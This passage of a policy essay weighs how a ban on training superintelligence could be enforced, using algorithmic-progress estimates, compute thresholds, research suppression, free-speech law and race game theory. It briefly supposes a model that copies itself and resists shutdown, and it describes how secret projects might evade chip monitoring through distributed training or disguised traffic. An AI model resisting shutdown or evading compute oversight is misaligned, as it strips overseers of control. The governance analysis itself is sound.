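A fixed end date also carries risks, because companies could hoard chips and prepare secret plans for the day the ban expired, and safety research might not be ready by then. A ban that ends when certain conditions are met avoids this problem because lifting it depends on evidence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, using test results lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2, and in another it shortens the average from 6.3 years to 4.2. But he warns that legislators could struggle to write sensible safety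 criteria precisely enough.

A law could use both methods by requiring a vote every few years on whether to continue the halt and stating in advance what evidence would justify the next small increase in the training threshold. Developers would then have to show only that the next models were safe enough, which is much easier than showing that every future AI would be. If tests went badly, regulators could lower the threshold again.

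Supporters of a permanent ban have good reason to dislike this arrangement, because every vote would be another chance to end the ban.

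## How much would have to be watched as training gets cheaper

However often governments renewed a ban, training methods could go on improving between the votes. If training a superintelligence took 100,000 chips today, inspectors could ignore anyone with a few hundred. A method that did the same job with a tenth of the compute would bring the number down to 10,000, and another such method would bring it to 1,000. The enforcer has to watch every computer at least as large as the smallest dangerous one. Matthew Barnett's police state arrives when that computer is small enough to sit in a bedroom, and how soon this happens depends mostly on one number. Call it g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. After t years,

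smallest dangerous computer = smallest dangerous computer today ÷ g^t

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty counts capacity in H100-equivalents, so its limit allows the same amount of computing power even as chips get faster. But faster chips make a dangerous amount of capacity cheaper and easier to hide, and eventually they put it inside ordinary home computers. According to Barnett, the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so the same money buys about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much each year. Training methods have improved much faster than that.

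### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from standard collections, such as Wikipedia articles. They fitted an equation in which performance depends on the model's size, the amount of training data and the year, which stands in for better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 3. Their margin of error, 5 to 14 months, puts g between 1.8 and 5.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures, a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling prices of open models.

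The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now gain a lot from what they do afterwards, such as training the model to reason step by step, so the estimate of 3 is probably too low for recent systems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. To separate better methods from bigger computers, they needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data on only three, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. Comparing models within a family shows how much extra compute helps, and the calculation credits methods with the rest of the improvement over time:

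g = exp(yearly capability gain from better methods ÷ capability gain per unit of log compute)

Their averages were 0.297 and 0.168, which gives a g of about 6. The three families separately gave 5, 4 and 20. The high figure comes from LLaMA 3.1, where extra compute seemed to help less, so the formula attributed more of the progress to methods. The researchers are suspicious of this figure but found no strong reason to leave it out. With statistical error included, their range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. That calculation uses the models that set new records for capability. When they used the models with the best methods instead, the central estimate rose to 9.

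The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows pre-training. It fits a line through the models that needed the least compute for their capability, and finds that the compute needed to catch up with a known capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This may be too high, because newer models are more likely to have had the test questions in their training data, and because reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. But Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the 2025 benchmark paper and has criticised MIRI's method, agrees that a factor of 3 a year is too low for catching up.

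So the estimates differ partly because they measure different things. They also depend on statistical assumptions, and Anson Ho, who led both Ho papers, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of these assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. He also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a ban would be harder to enforce, because work such as cleaning up a collection of textbooks is hard to recognize as AI research.

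### From sixteen chips to one

The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Suppose this limit is only just safe today. It becomes equivalent to a limit of one chip after

t = ln(16) ÷ ln(g) years

A gaming computer may have about a tenth of an H100's capacity, which is the low end of MIRI's estimate. Replacing 16 with 160 in the same formula therefore gives the time when the limit would reach home computers.

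| Yearly progress (g) | Limit falls to one H100 | Limit falls to one gaming computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 29 years | 53 years |
| 1.3 | 11 years | 19 years |
| 3 | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 6 | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 60 | 8 months | 15 months |

By the same arithmetic, an enforcer would gain little just by making chips scarce. Training methods that become three times as efficient each year would cancel Barnett's elevenfold rise in hardware costs in a little over two years, while progress in chips alone would take a decade.

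Carlsmith applies the 2024 estimate to a secret project that keeps working while the leading developer stops. With 10% of the leader's compute, the project catches up in a little over two years, and with 1% it takes about four and a half. If g were 1.3, these times would be roughly 9 and 18 years.

But catching up only brings the project to the level where the leader stopped. If that level was safe, the danger starts when the project tries to go further, without a better model to imitate or others' published results to follow. MIRI's range of 16 to 60 is therefore much better evidence of how quickly others could reproduce today's best models than of how quickly anyone could lower the cost of training the first superintelligence.

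### How much a ban would slow the research

All of these rates come from years when spending on AI was rising, and Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly if a ban leaves fewer people working on them with less compute for experiments.

There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reports that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances, and couldn't just scale them up from smaller versions. The gains may also be smaller on small machines. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), total progress in training methods could be as little as twentyfold for runs of about 10^16 FLOP, which is less than hardware improved. An H100 does that much computing in ten seconds, and 16 of them could do fifty million times as much in a year, so we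 can't simply apply the result to the groups of chips a treaty would leave alone. Still, it suggests that the smallest dangerous computer might shrink more slowly as it gets smaller.

Some progress would continue even if training runs stopped growing. On the capability scale in the 2025 benchmark paper, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute had stayed constant. So progress might continue at about half its previous pace until a shortage of experiments slowed the search for better methods. A limit on compute would also give people more reason to find methods that need less of it.

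Nobody knows what g would be under a ban. If it fell from 3 to 1.3, every stage would take about four times as long. That would greatly help a twenty-year halt, but it would only postpone the problem for a permanent ban, because any g above 1 eventually makes home computers dangerous unless training methods reach a point where they can't become more efficient.

The amount of computing needed to train a superintelligence presumably has a floor, since no method can do it with no computing at all. If the floor were as high as 10^24 FLOP, Matthew Barnett's brain-based guess for human-level AI, a gaming computer with a tenth of an H100's capacity would need more than 300 years to finish the training. Home computers would then become dangerous only if people linked hundreds of them together or chips kept improving. Barnett sees little reason why the requirement should stop falling at the brain's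 level, because evolution wasn't trying to make brains easy to manufacture. No one knows where the floor is, but it may matter more to a permanent ban than the present value of g.

Assuming a steady rate of progress could also mislead the enforcer. At the scale of training common in 2023, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of network called an LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. If progress usually comes in such jumps, inspectors might see almost no progress for twenty years, and then somebody might publish a design that needs a sixteenth of the compute. The safe limit would immediately drop from 16 chips to one.

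AI systems that can do AI research might raise g instead of letting it fall. They wouldn't need salaries, and rules aimed at human researchers would do little to stop them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop in which AI improves the software that makes AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. If such a loop is possible without more hardware, limits on hardware would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. The Chicago team's findings count against this, because AI systems doing research would also need large computers to test their best ideas. The disagreement is about whether small experiments are enough. If they are, a few chips running a good research model could seriously weaken a ban. Otherwise, inspections of large data centres would still cover most of the problem.

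### Policing the use of models

Once a dangerous model existed, a ban would have to control inference as well as training. Governments might have only months before anyone could download a similar model, because competitors often match the leading models quickly and some publish their weights.

MIRI researcher Peter Barnett says the leading open-weight models are around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring under the treaty could run one. He thinks it very likely that a dangerous model could also run on an unmonitored group.

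He describes two ways to police inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research. Or they could check that chips run only approved models. The second approach seems much less intrusive, since inspectors wouldn't have to know what people asked the model. But either approach would have to cover even small groups of chips, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

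How small a computing facility inspectors would have to watch depends on what a few copies of the model can do. Developers can make current reasoning models more capable by letting them run longer. If a dangerous result required an enormous amount of computation, it could only come from large data centres, where inspectors would already be. A model that could give one person step-by-step help with a weapon would be far worse, because a single copy would be enough.

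A model that could copy itself to new computers and resist attempts to shut it down would be even worse. Peter Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme responses, including shutting down the internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. He notes that even these might fail because some data centres have shielding. Watching people would not help much by then, so a ban has to stop anyone from training such a model.

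### Data centres, then firms, then homes

The 16-chip calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because Scher and colleagues chose their limit to leave a margin for error. A more realistic estimate should start from the compute needed to train a superintelligence today. Suppose this is 10^28 FLOP, an illustrative figure, and that a secret project is willing to train for a year. The table shows how long it would be before each kind of computer could complete that training run.

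| Yearly progress (g) | Data centre with 10,000 H100s | Firm or laboratory with 16 H100s | One gaming computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 36 years | 104 years | 157 years |
| 1.3 | 13 years | 38 years | 57 years |
| 3 | 3 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| 6 | 2 years | 5.5 years | 8 years |
| 60 | 10 months | 2.4 years | 3.7 years |

If the true requirement is ten times higher or lower, every date moves by about two years when g is 3 and about nine years when it is 1.3. The table leaves out progress in chips. If home computers became 1.3 times faster every year as well, the 57 years in the last column would shrink to about 29.

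Until the date in the data-centre column, an enforcer would have to watch only very large sites, and most people would never meet an inspector. Over the following years, the smallest computer that could train a dangerous system shrinks from a large data centre to a few servers, so inspectors would have to find private server rooms in companies and universities. Enforcement would then resemble a strict tax authority more than a police state, though it would cover many thousands of organisations.

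After the date in the next column, the treaty's 16-chip limit is no longer safe. The authorities would have to register individual workstations, and then home computers. Peter Barnett writes that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point if methods kept improving, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

Monitoring could extend into private life sooner than this if people learned to train one model on many small groups of computers in different places. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred such groups working together at full efficiency would need a week. Engineers haven't reached full efficiency over the internet, but they are making progress. Peter Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, on computers whose owners didn't have to trust one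 another.

The treaty already forbids linking chips like this without monitoring, but it is difficult to catch people who do it. Peter Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, lowering the number of chips allowed in each group, or using intelligence agencies to find the projects. Internet providers could also look for the traffic that such training produces, although a competent team might disguise it. Providers would then have to check the traffic of millions of people who have no AI chips, perhaps years before any one home computer became dangerous.

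The enforcer would have to decide when to take each of these steps without knowing g. Peter Barnett thinks there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so he advises them to act early. Acting early is sensible when the step is counting chips in data centres, but much more troubling when it is inspecting homes. On the table's assumptions, a cautious regulator who planned for a g of 60 would want to inspect homes in under four years, while one who planned for 1.3 would wait more than half a century. Researchers can't yet rule out either rate for a world with a ban, and an official who waited too long might be unable to correct the mistake.

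Governments can at least make the middle stage easier now. Peter Barnett recommends selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing from large data centres instead. Governments could also require that new chips work only if their location is verified. With fewer private server rooms to find, inspectors could lower the limit a long way without searching many buildings. But these measures wouldn't affect the millions of gaming computers people already own.

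## Whether AI research knowledge could be suppressed

People already own millions of gaming computers, so a permanent ban might eventually depend on nobody finding out how to build a superintelligence with one. Governments would then have to control ideas as well as chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but their draft treaty does so because better methods would otherwise undo its limits on hardware.

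Besides steady improvement and sudden jumps like the Transformer, a concern is that researchers might find a completely different approach to AI. One modelled on the brain, for example, might need so little computing power that inspectors counting AI chips would never notice it.

### What the treaty would forbid

The draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. It lists four kinds:

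- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train a model outside monitored sites, for example on many small groups of chips
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty's technical agency would divide this work into controlled research, which scientists could do under monitoring, and prohibited research. Governments would have to stop people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The list is long because a company might otherwise hire a researcher in one country to operate chips in another, and each government could say the violation happened elsewhere.

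Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs, modelling the climate or controlling robots that do specific tasks. The agency could extend the restrictions to other approaches, including brain-inspired AI and the rule-based programs from AI's early decades, if they began to look promising. The director could also use emergency powers to change which research is banned, so a legal project could suddenly become a crime.

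Each country would choose its own penalties, as long as they were severe enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also expect some people to make forbidden discoveries by accident, so every country would need a secure way for researchers to report these discoveries and keep them from spreading.

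### Mathematics near the line

Methods that developers already use suggest what the first category might cover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 of them from the first stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett worked out from the original papers how much hardware the inventors had used. The table gives five examples, with his figures converted to H100s.

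| Method | What it does | Neighbouring subject | Hardware used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | splits text into common fragments | data compression | 2% of an H100 |
| Transformer (2017) | relates each word in a text to the others | statistics of language | 9% of an H100 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | numerical analysis | 15% of an H100 |
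| ZeRO (2020) | spreads the training of one model over many chips | distributed computing | 51 H100s |
| FlashAttention (2022) | gets the same result with less movement of data in memory | computer architecture | 2.6 H100s |

None of these looks like weapons research. Byte-pair encoding began in 1994 as a way to make computer files smaller. AdamW, also on Barnett's list, is a rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training. It belongs to optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of something, which engineers also use to schedule aircraft and design bridges.

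The exemption for particular uses is hard to apply to research on training methods, because a hospital team that finds a faster way to train a scan reader may well have found a faster way to train a chatbot. Officials would have to decide whether the improvement was significant, and they might not know until somebody had tried it on a large model, which the treaty forbids. They could approve the scan reader and classify the method, but then other hospitals couldn't learn the method.

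Safety research can also make AI systems more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to make the systems safer. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Banning such work during a temporary halt would obstruct the safety research that the halt is supposed to make time for. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a permanent ban, because nobody would need to know how to make a superintelligence safe.

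### Watching the researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues' treaty would focus on the thousands or tens of thousands of people who could advance the most capable systems.

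American and Chinese officials would interview these researchers, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. Governments would track where they worked, and auditors would work inside organisations whose legal work resembled banned work. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet weapons scientists after 1994.

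*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the treaty's lead author, collects 28 possible measures. Some are mild, such as requiring several employees of a company to sign a statement that it is doing no forbidden work. Others include lie detectors, sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' work computers, and secure offices where phones aren't allowed. High-risk organisations would submit results for review before publication. An AI could read their code and report only suspected violations, so inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets.

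Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects. A government hiding a large project would have to trust hundreds of employees, any of whom might be frightened of superintelligence. But these methods work much less well against three friends with a few computers. About half of the innovations in Peter Barnett's list could have been made with eight H100s or fewer, and eight is half of what the treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. Scher doesn't know of any method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

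Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to make a government highly confident that no illegal AI research project existed "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than anything needed to control chips. But he is fairly optimistic that a determined government could deter most illegal research within its own borders, even if it would struggle to check a rival's. A five-year halt could survive a few undetected experiments, so its enforcers could do without most of this surveillance, but those experiments matter more the longer a ban has to last.

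### Atomic secrets

Governments have tried to suppress dangerous knowledge before, most thoroughly in nuclear physics. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons or producing their fuel is secret in the United States unless officials decide otherwise. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry, but the principle is still law.

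In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to secret documents and pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never had to decide whether the born-secret rule violates the right to free speech. The Progressive published the article that November.

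The government already had evidence that outsiders could work out a design for the simpler atomic bomb. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists to design one using public sources and the laboratory's computers. This was the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might be next to get the bomb. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), its conclusion was that a government with limited resources could produce a credible design. The National Security Archive (2003) had earlier put the work at three person-years and said the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. By law, the physicists' notes were secret as soon as they wrote them.

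The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, describes the report as an official finding that essentially no secrets remained in bomb design. That may go too far, because the Nuclear Museum notes that two reviewers, Eby and Germain, got different results when they checked the design with better computer programs. Censors have blacked out so much of their critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the errors were, and nobody built the bomb to test the design.

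Even with a perfect design, the physicists would have had no plutonium, and that shortage has limited the spread of nuclear weapons much more than the secrecy of the designs has.

Atomic secrecy had some early success. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists, who had tested less pure graphite, instead chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. But stopping publication can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

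### Codes that other people found

AI research is more like cryptography than bomb-making, since AI research and cryptography both consist largely of mathematics and software. In April 1978 the US government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had tried to patent. The government acted under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions. His university protested, newspapers covered the story, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

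The National Security Agency then tried persuasion. From 1981 it asked cryptographers to submit their papers to it before publication, but left the decision to them. Some cooperated, and the agency seldom asked for changes. Davida opposed even this arrangement.

Controls on encryption software lasted longer. The State Department classed it as a military product until 1996, so exporting it required the same kind of licence as exporting weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A district court ruled that computer code is speech, and a panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999. The full appeals court set that ruling aside to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in early 2000, before the rehearing. By then, people could legally get around the controls by exporting the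 same programs as printed books and scanning them into computers abroad.

Britain kept a more important discovery secret from the start. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that two people could communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ told the public nothing until 1997, but outsiders found the same results two to six years after GCHQ did. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea and a version of Williamson's method in 1976, and a team at MIT published the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. Most of internet security now relies on these published methods.

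Some secrets have lasted longer. By 1974, researchers at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes, and the National Security Agency asked them to keep it secret. Academics didn't publish it until around 1990. Keeping AI research secret for about sixteen years would be a great success for a temporary halt, but would barely matter to a ban meant to last for centuries.

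### Viruses, money and journals

Biologists have mostly faced limits on funding and publication rather than secrecy laws. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the methods, and flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals published them later that year. The researchers resumed their experiments in early 2013.

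The funding halt of 2014 to 2017 came next, and the White House ordered another in May 2025. Both applied mainly to scientists who depended on federal money. In 2018 a Canadian team backed by a drug company published how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order pieces of DNA.

Funding limits would be even weaker in AI, because private companies pay for most of the leading research. But supporters of a ban can take some encouragement from the biologists, many of whom accepted the restrictions without any threat of prison because they could see for themselves why the work was dangerous.

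### Andreessen's story

In July 2024 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said that Biden administration officials had threatened to treat AI like atomic physics. According to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024), the two men had warned that regulating the technology itself, instead of its uses, might require banning some kinds of higher mathematics. They say the officials replied that "we classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era", that the research had vanished, and that the government could do this again for AI. Andreessen repeated the story later that year.

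The story rests on the two men's account of a private conversation. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes them saying that they met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, but this doesn't establish that either official made the remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagreed with Andreessen about whether officials at the administration's meetings on AI wanted a few companies to control the technology, but this isn't a denial of the remark about physics.

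In March 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's comments, according to the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks hadn't served in the Biden administration, so his reply adds little evidence. An official may well have said something like this, perhaps loosely or as a joke, but none of this evidence shows that the government had a plan.

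The claim is wrong about the history. Nuclear physicists kept publishing throughout the Cold War, and officials kept secret mainly the parts that concerned weapons and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act also covers only nuclear information. An administration would have needed a new law from Congress to make private AI research secret from the moment it was created.

### What free-speech law would allow

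Such a law would be hard to defend in American courts. Judges are especially reluctant to block publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing secret government papers on the Vietnam War. The order against The Progressive is a rare exception, and it lasted only about six months. A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because the Supreme Court has held since 1957 that the government can't use an international agreement to escape the Bill of Rights.

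But courts would probably allow more than this suggests. Running a forbidden experiment on a cluster of chips is conduct, which the government can regulate much more freely than a paper. The government can also require silence from people who accept secret work, as it does with CIA officers. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful skills to foreign terrorist groups, though it stressed that people remained free to speak independently.

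The courts are most likely to strike down the clauses against teaching and publishing, which matter most for keeping an idea from spreading. If they did, an American could legally publish a forbidden method, which would put the United States in breach of the treaty. China's leaders wouldn't have this problem, and might doubt that the United States could keep its side of the agreement. The courts might well uphold the clauses if a majority of judges believed that one published method could cause human extinction, but that would depend largely on how convincing the evidence was at the time.

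### Fear of prison and shortage of chips

The cryptographers who rediscovered GCHQ's secrets had jobs, colleagues and the right to publish. Someone trying to rediscover suppressed AI research under a ban might have none of these. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, although he calls the figure speculative.

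If the rate of discovery were proportional to effort,

expected wait = wait at full effort ÷ share of effort remaining

The MIT team found Cocks's method about four years after he did. With a tenth of the effort, a similar rediscovery would take 40 years on average, and with a hundredth it would take 400. People who say that ideas can't be suppressed tend to overlook how long these delays could be. But an idea can appear well before its average wait is over. If discoveries happen at random at a steady rate, an idea with an expected wait of 400 years has a 22% chance of appearing within a century, and one with an expected wait of 40 years has a 92% chance. A permanent ban would also have to hold back every dangerous idea.

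An AI research idea might not be useful without a large computer. Several researchers separately invented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each of a neural network's parameters should change, in the 1970s and 1980s. But its most impressive results came only after 2010, when researchers had much faster chips and far more data. A 1975 ban on large computers would have delayed modern AI more than a ban on the mathematics would have.

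New methods need to be tested at scale, so Scher would have inspectors examine the code for training runs on monitored chips. If the code contained a method that nobody had published before the ban, they would know that someone had been doing forbidden research. A secret team could still invent the method, but would have trouble testing it at a large enough scale to matter.

Peter Barnett's figures don't show how much limits on chips would slow AI research. They leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the total computing the inventors used. They also come from years when computing was plentiful and researchers had little reason to use less of it. In his data, the hardware used for each innovation roughly doubled every year. If that continued to 2028, a typical innovation would use about a thousand H100s, and limits on chips might then slow the research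 considerably. But a quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no computing in total, because their inventors only had to show that a faster calculation gave the same answer.

Time might also help the enforcer, because people forget skills that nobody practises. In the 2000s American weapons engineers found that they no longer knew how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that their predecessors had produced in the 1980s. Most of the experts had left and the records were poor, so relearning the process took years. A ban that closed AI laboratories for two generations could cause similar losses, although AI researchers have published far more of what they know than bomb-makers have. People could also learn much of this knowledge from the open-weight models that have already been released.

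### When machines have the ideas

These precedents all involve human researchers, who have careers to lose and colleagues who might report them. AI companies are trying to automate much of AI research, and Scher thinks AI systems may be doing a large share or even all of it by the time any treaty takes effect.

A secret project now needs both experts and chips. Once AI could replace the experts, the project would need only chips, and most of the gentler checks would lose their value. Inspectors would have no research staff to interview, and a person working alone with a hundred copies of a model would have no employees to inform on him. Fear of prison would still deter that person, but it wouldn't slow the copies' work. A few lawbreakers could direct as much research as thousands of people do now, so Scher's estimate that only 1–10% of the effort would remain would no longer hold.

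Rediscovery would also get easier. The enforcer could suppress a paper, but a capable model might produce the same idea whenever someone asked how to train a network with less compute. The user might not know that the answer was illegal. Since so much research would consist of running a model, the authorities would also have to police inference on small groups of chips.

Constant surveillance would obviously violate a scientist's rights, but it raises far fewer objections when its subject is an AI system, so machines would be easier to police in this respect. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, and could also scan them for AI research. The AI's owner would still have a claim to privacy, because records of the AI's activity would include everything the owner asked for.

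Scher would prefer to stop anyone from developing a model that can do AI research. He suggests, for example, limiting programming code to perhaps 5% of a new model's training data and requiring the finished model to score badly on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet prove from a failed test that a model lacks an ability. For models that already exist, he considers making chips that run only approved models. The closest precedent he knows of is the software that film and music companies use to prevent copying, which people have been getting around for decades.

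## Whether states would defect and how long a ban could last

A government that wanted to break the ban could order its own officials to hide the chips and the researchers. A permanent ban therefore needs the most capable governments to want it and keep wanting it. Many people think they wouldn't want one, because they see AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

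The race might instead be a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Each does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual defection would both be stable.

### What each side expects to gain

Carlsmith thinks a race to superintelligence could easily be a stag hunt. In his example, a government expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. He doesn't assign values to the outcomes in which people survive, so suppose the government values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the government's average payoff. In the last column, its leader thinks the risk of extinction is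 only 1%, whoever builds first, and that going slowly would remove it.

| Government | Rival | Carlsmith's risks | Risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 63 | 70 |
| races | holds back | 50 | 99 |
| holds back | races | 16 | 40 |
| races | races | 33 | 69 |

On Carlsmith's figures, a government should hold back if its rival does (63 against 50) and race if its rival races (33 against 16), so the two governments face a stag hunt. A leader who thinks the risk is 1% should race in both cases. This leader faces a prisoner's dilemma, but prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race only slightly. With slightly different values, the leader would prefer the mutual race and would refuse even a perfectly enforced treaty. Carlsmith warns about such actors, and one may be enough to cause a race, because a frightened government that expects its rival to race should race too.

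Trust matters even when both governments are frightened. The table suggests that a freeze could survive a little suspicion of cheating, although Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, thinks it would fail at the first suspicion. A government with Carlsmith's beliefs should hold back as long as it is at least 57% sure that its rival is doing the same. Inspections could therefore help a great deal without being perfect. Carlsmith also points out that expecting cheating can help cause it, since a country that announces that its rivals will cheat gives them a reason to do so.

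Carlsmith's example suits a pause better than a permanent ban, because his 10% is the risk that remains when both countries build superintelligence slowly. Under a permanent ban nobody builds it, so the 63 in the first row should be replaced by the value the government places on a world without superintelligence. The frightened government would keep the ban only if that value were more than 50, and the sceptical government only if it were more than 99.

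A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out this case in general. Take a world where nobody builds superintelligence as the starting point. A government should then hold back alongside its rival if

chance of catastrophe > gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

If catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, a leader should keep the ban only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 50%. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. A leader who thinks the risk is 1% should keep the ban only if extinction seems more than 99 times as bad as victory seems good. Many people would say extinction is that bad, but governments have taken much bigger risks for strategic reasons. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one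 in three and even.

### Who would be tempted first

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, compare the reward for speed with a catastrophic cost that everyone bears if anyone hurries. Two equal countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − cautious country's chance of winning) × (prize for first − prize for second) > shared cost

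If hurrying raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, the country gains by hurrying while its rival holds back only if the gap between first and second prize is more than 3.3 times the shared loss. Below that, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each country does best to hold back as long as the other does too.

Real countries aren't evenly matched, and the one behind may have more reason to cheat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that the race ends when someone wins. If the winner takes everything and both sides have a fairly good idea of what superintelligence requires, their formulas make mutual restraint between evenly matched countries stable when catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one country would instead win 88% of races on equal terms,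 it should hold back whenever its rival does. The rival should hold back only if catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

Lowering the risk from 15% to 1% raises the threshold for evenly matched countries only from 1.6 to 3.8. This is much less than 99 because Roussel and colleagues assume that a country gains speed only by accepting danger, so a country that takes little risk gets little advantage. A leader who believes that racing at full speed is nearly safe wouldn't accept that assumption, so 99 is the better guide to that leader's behavior.

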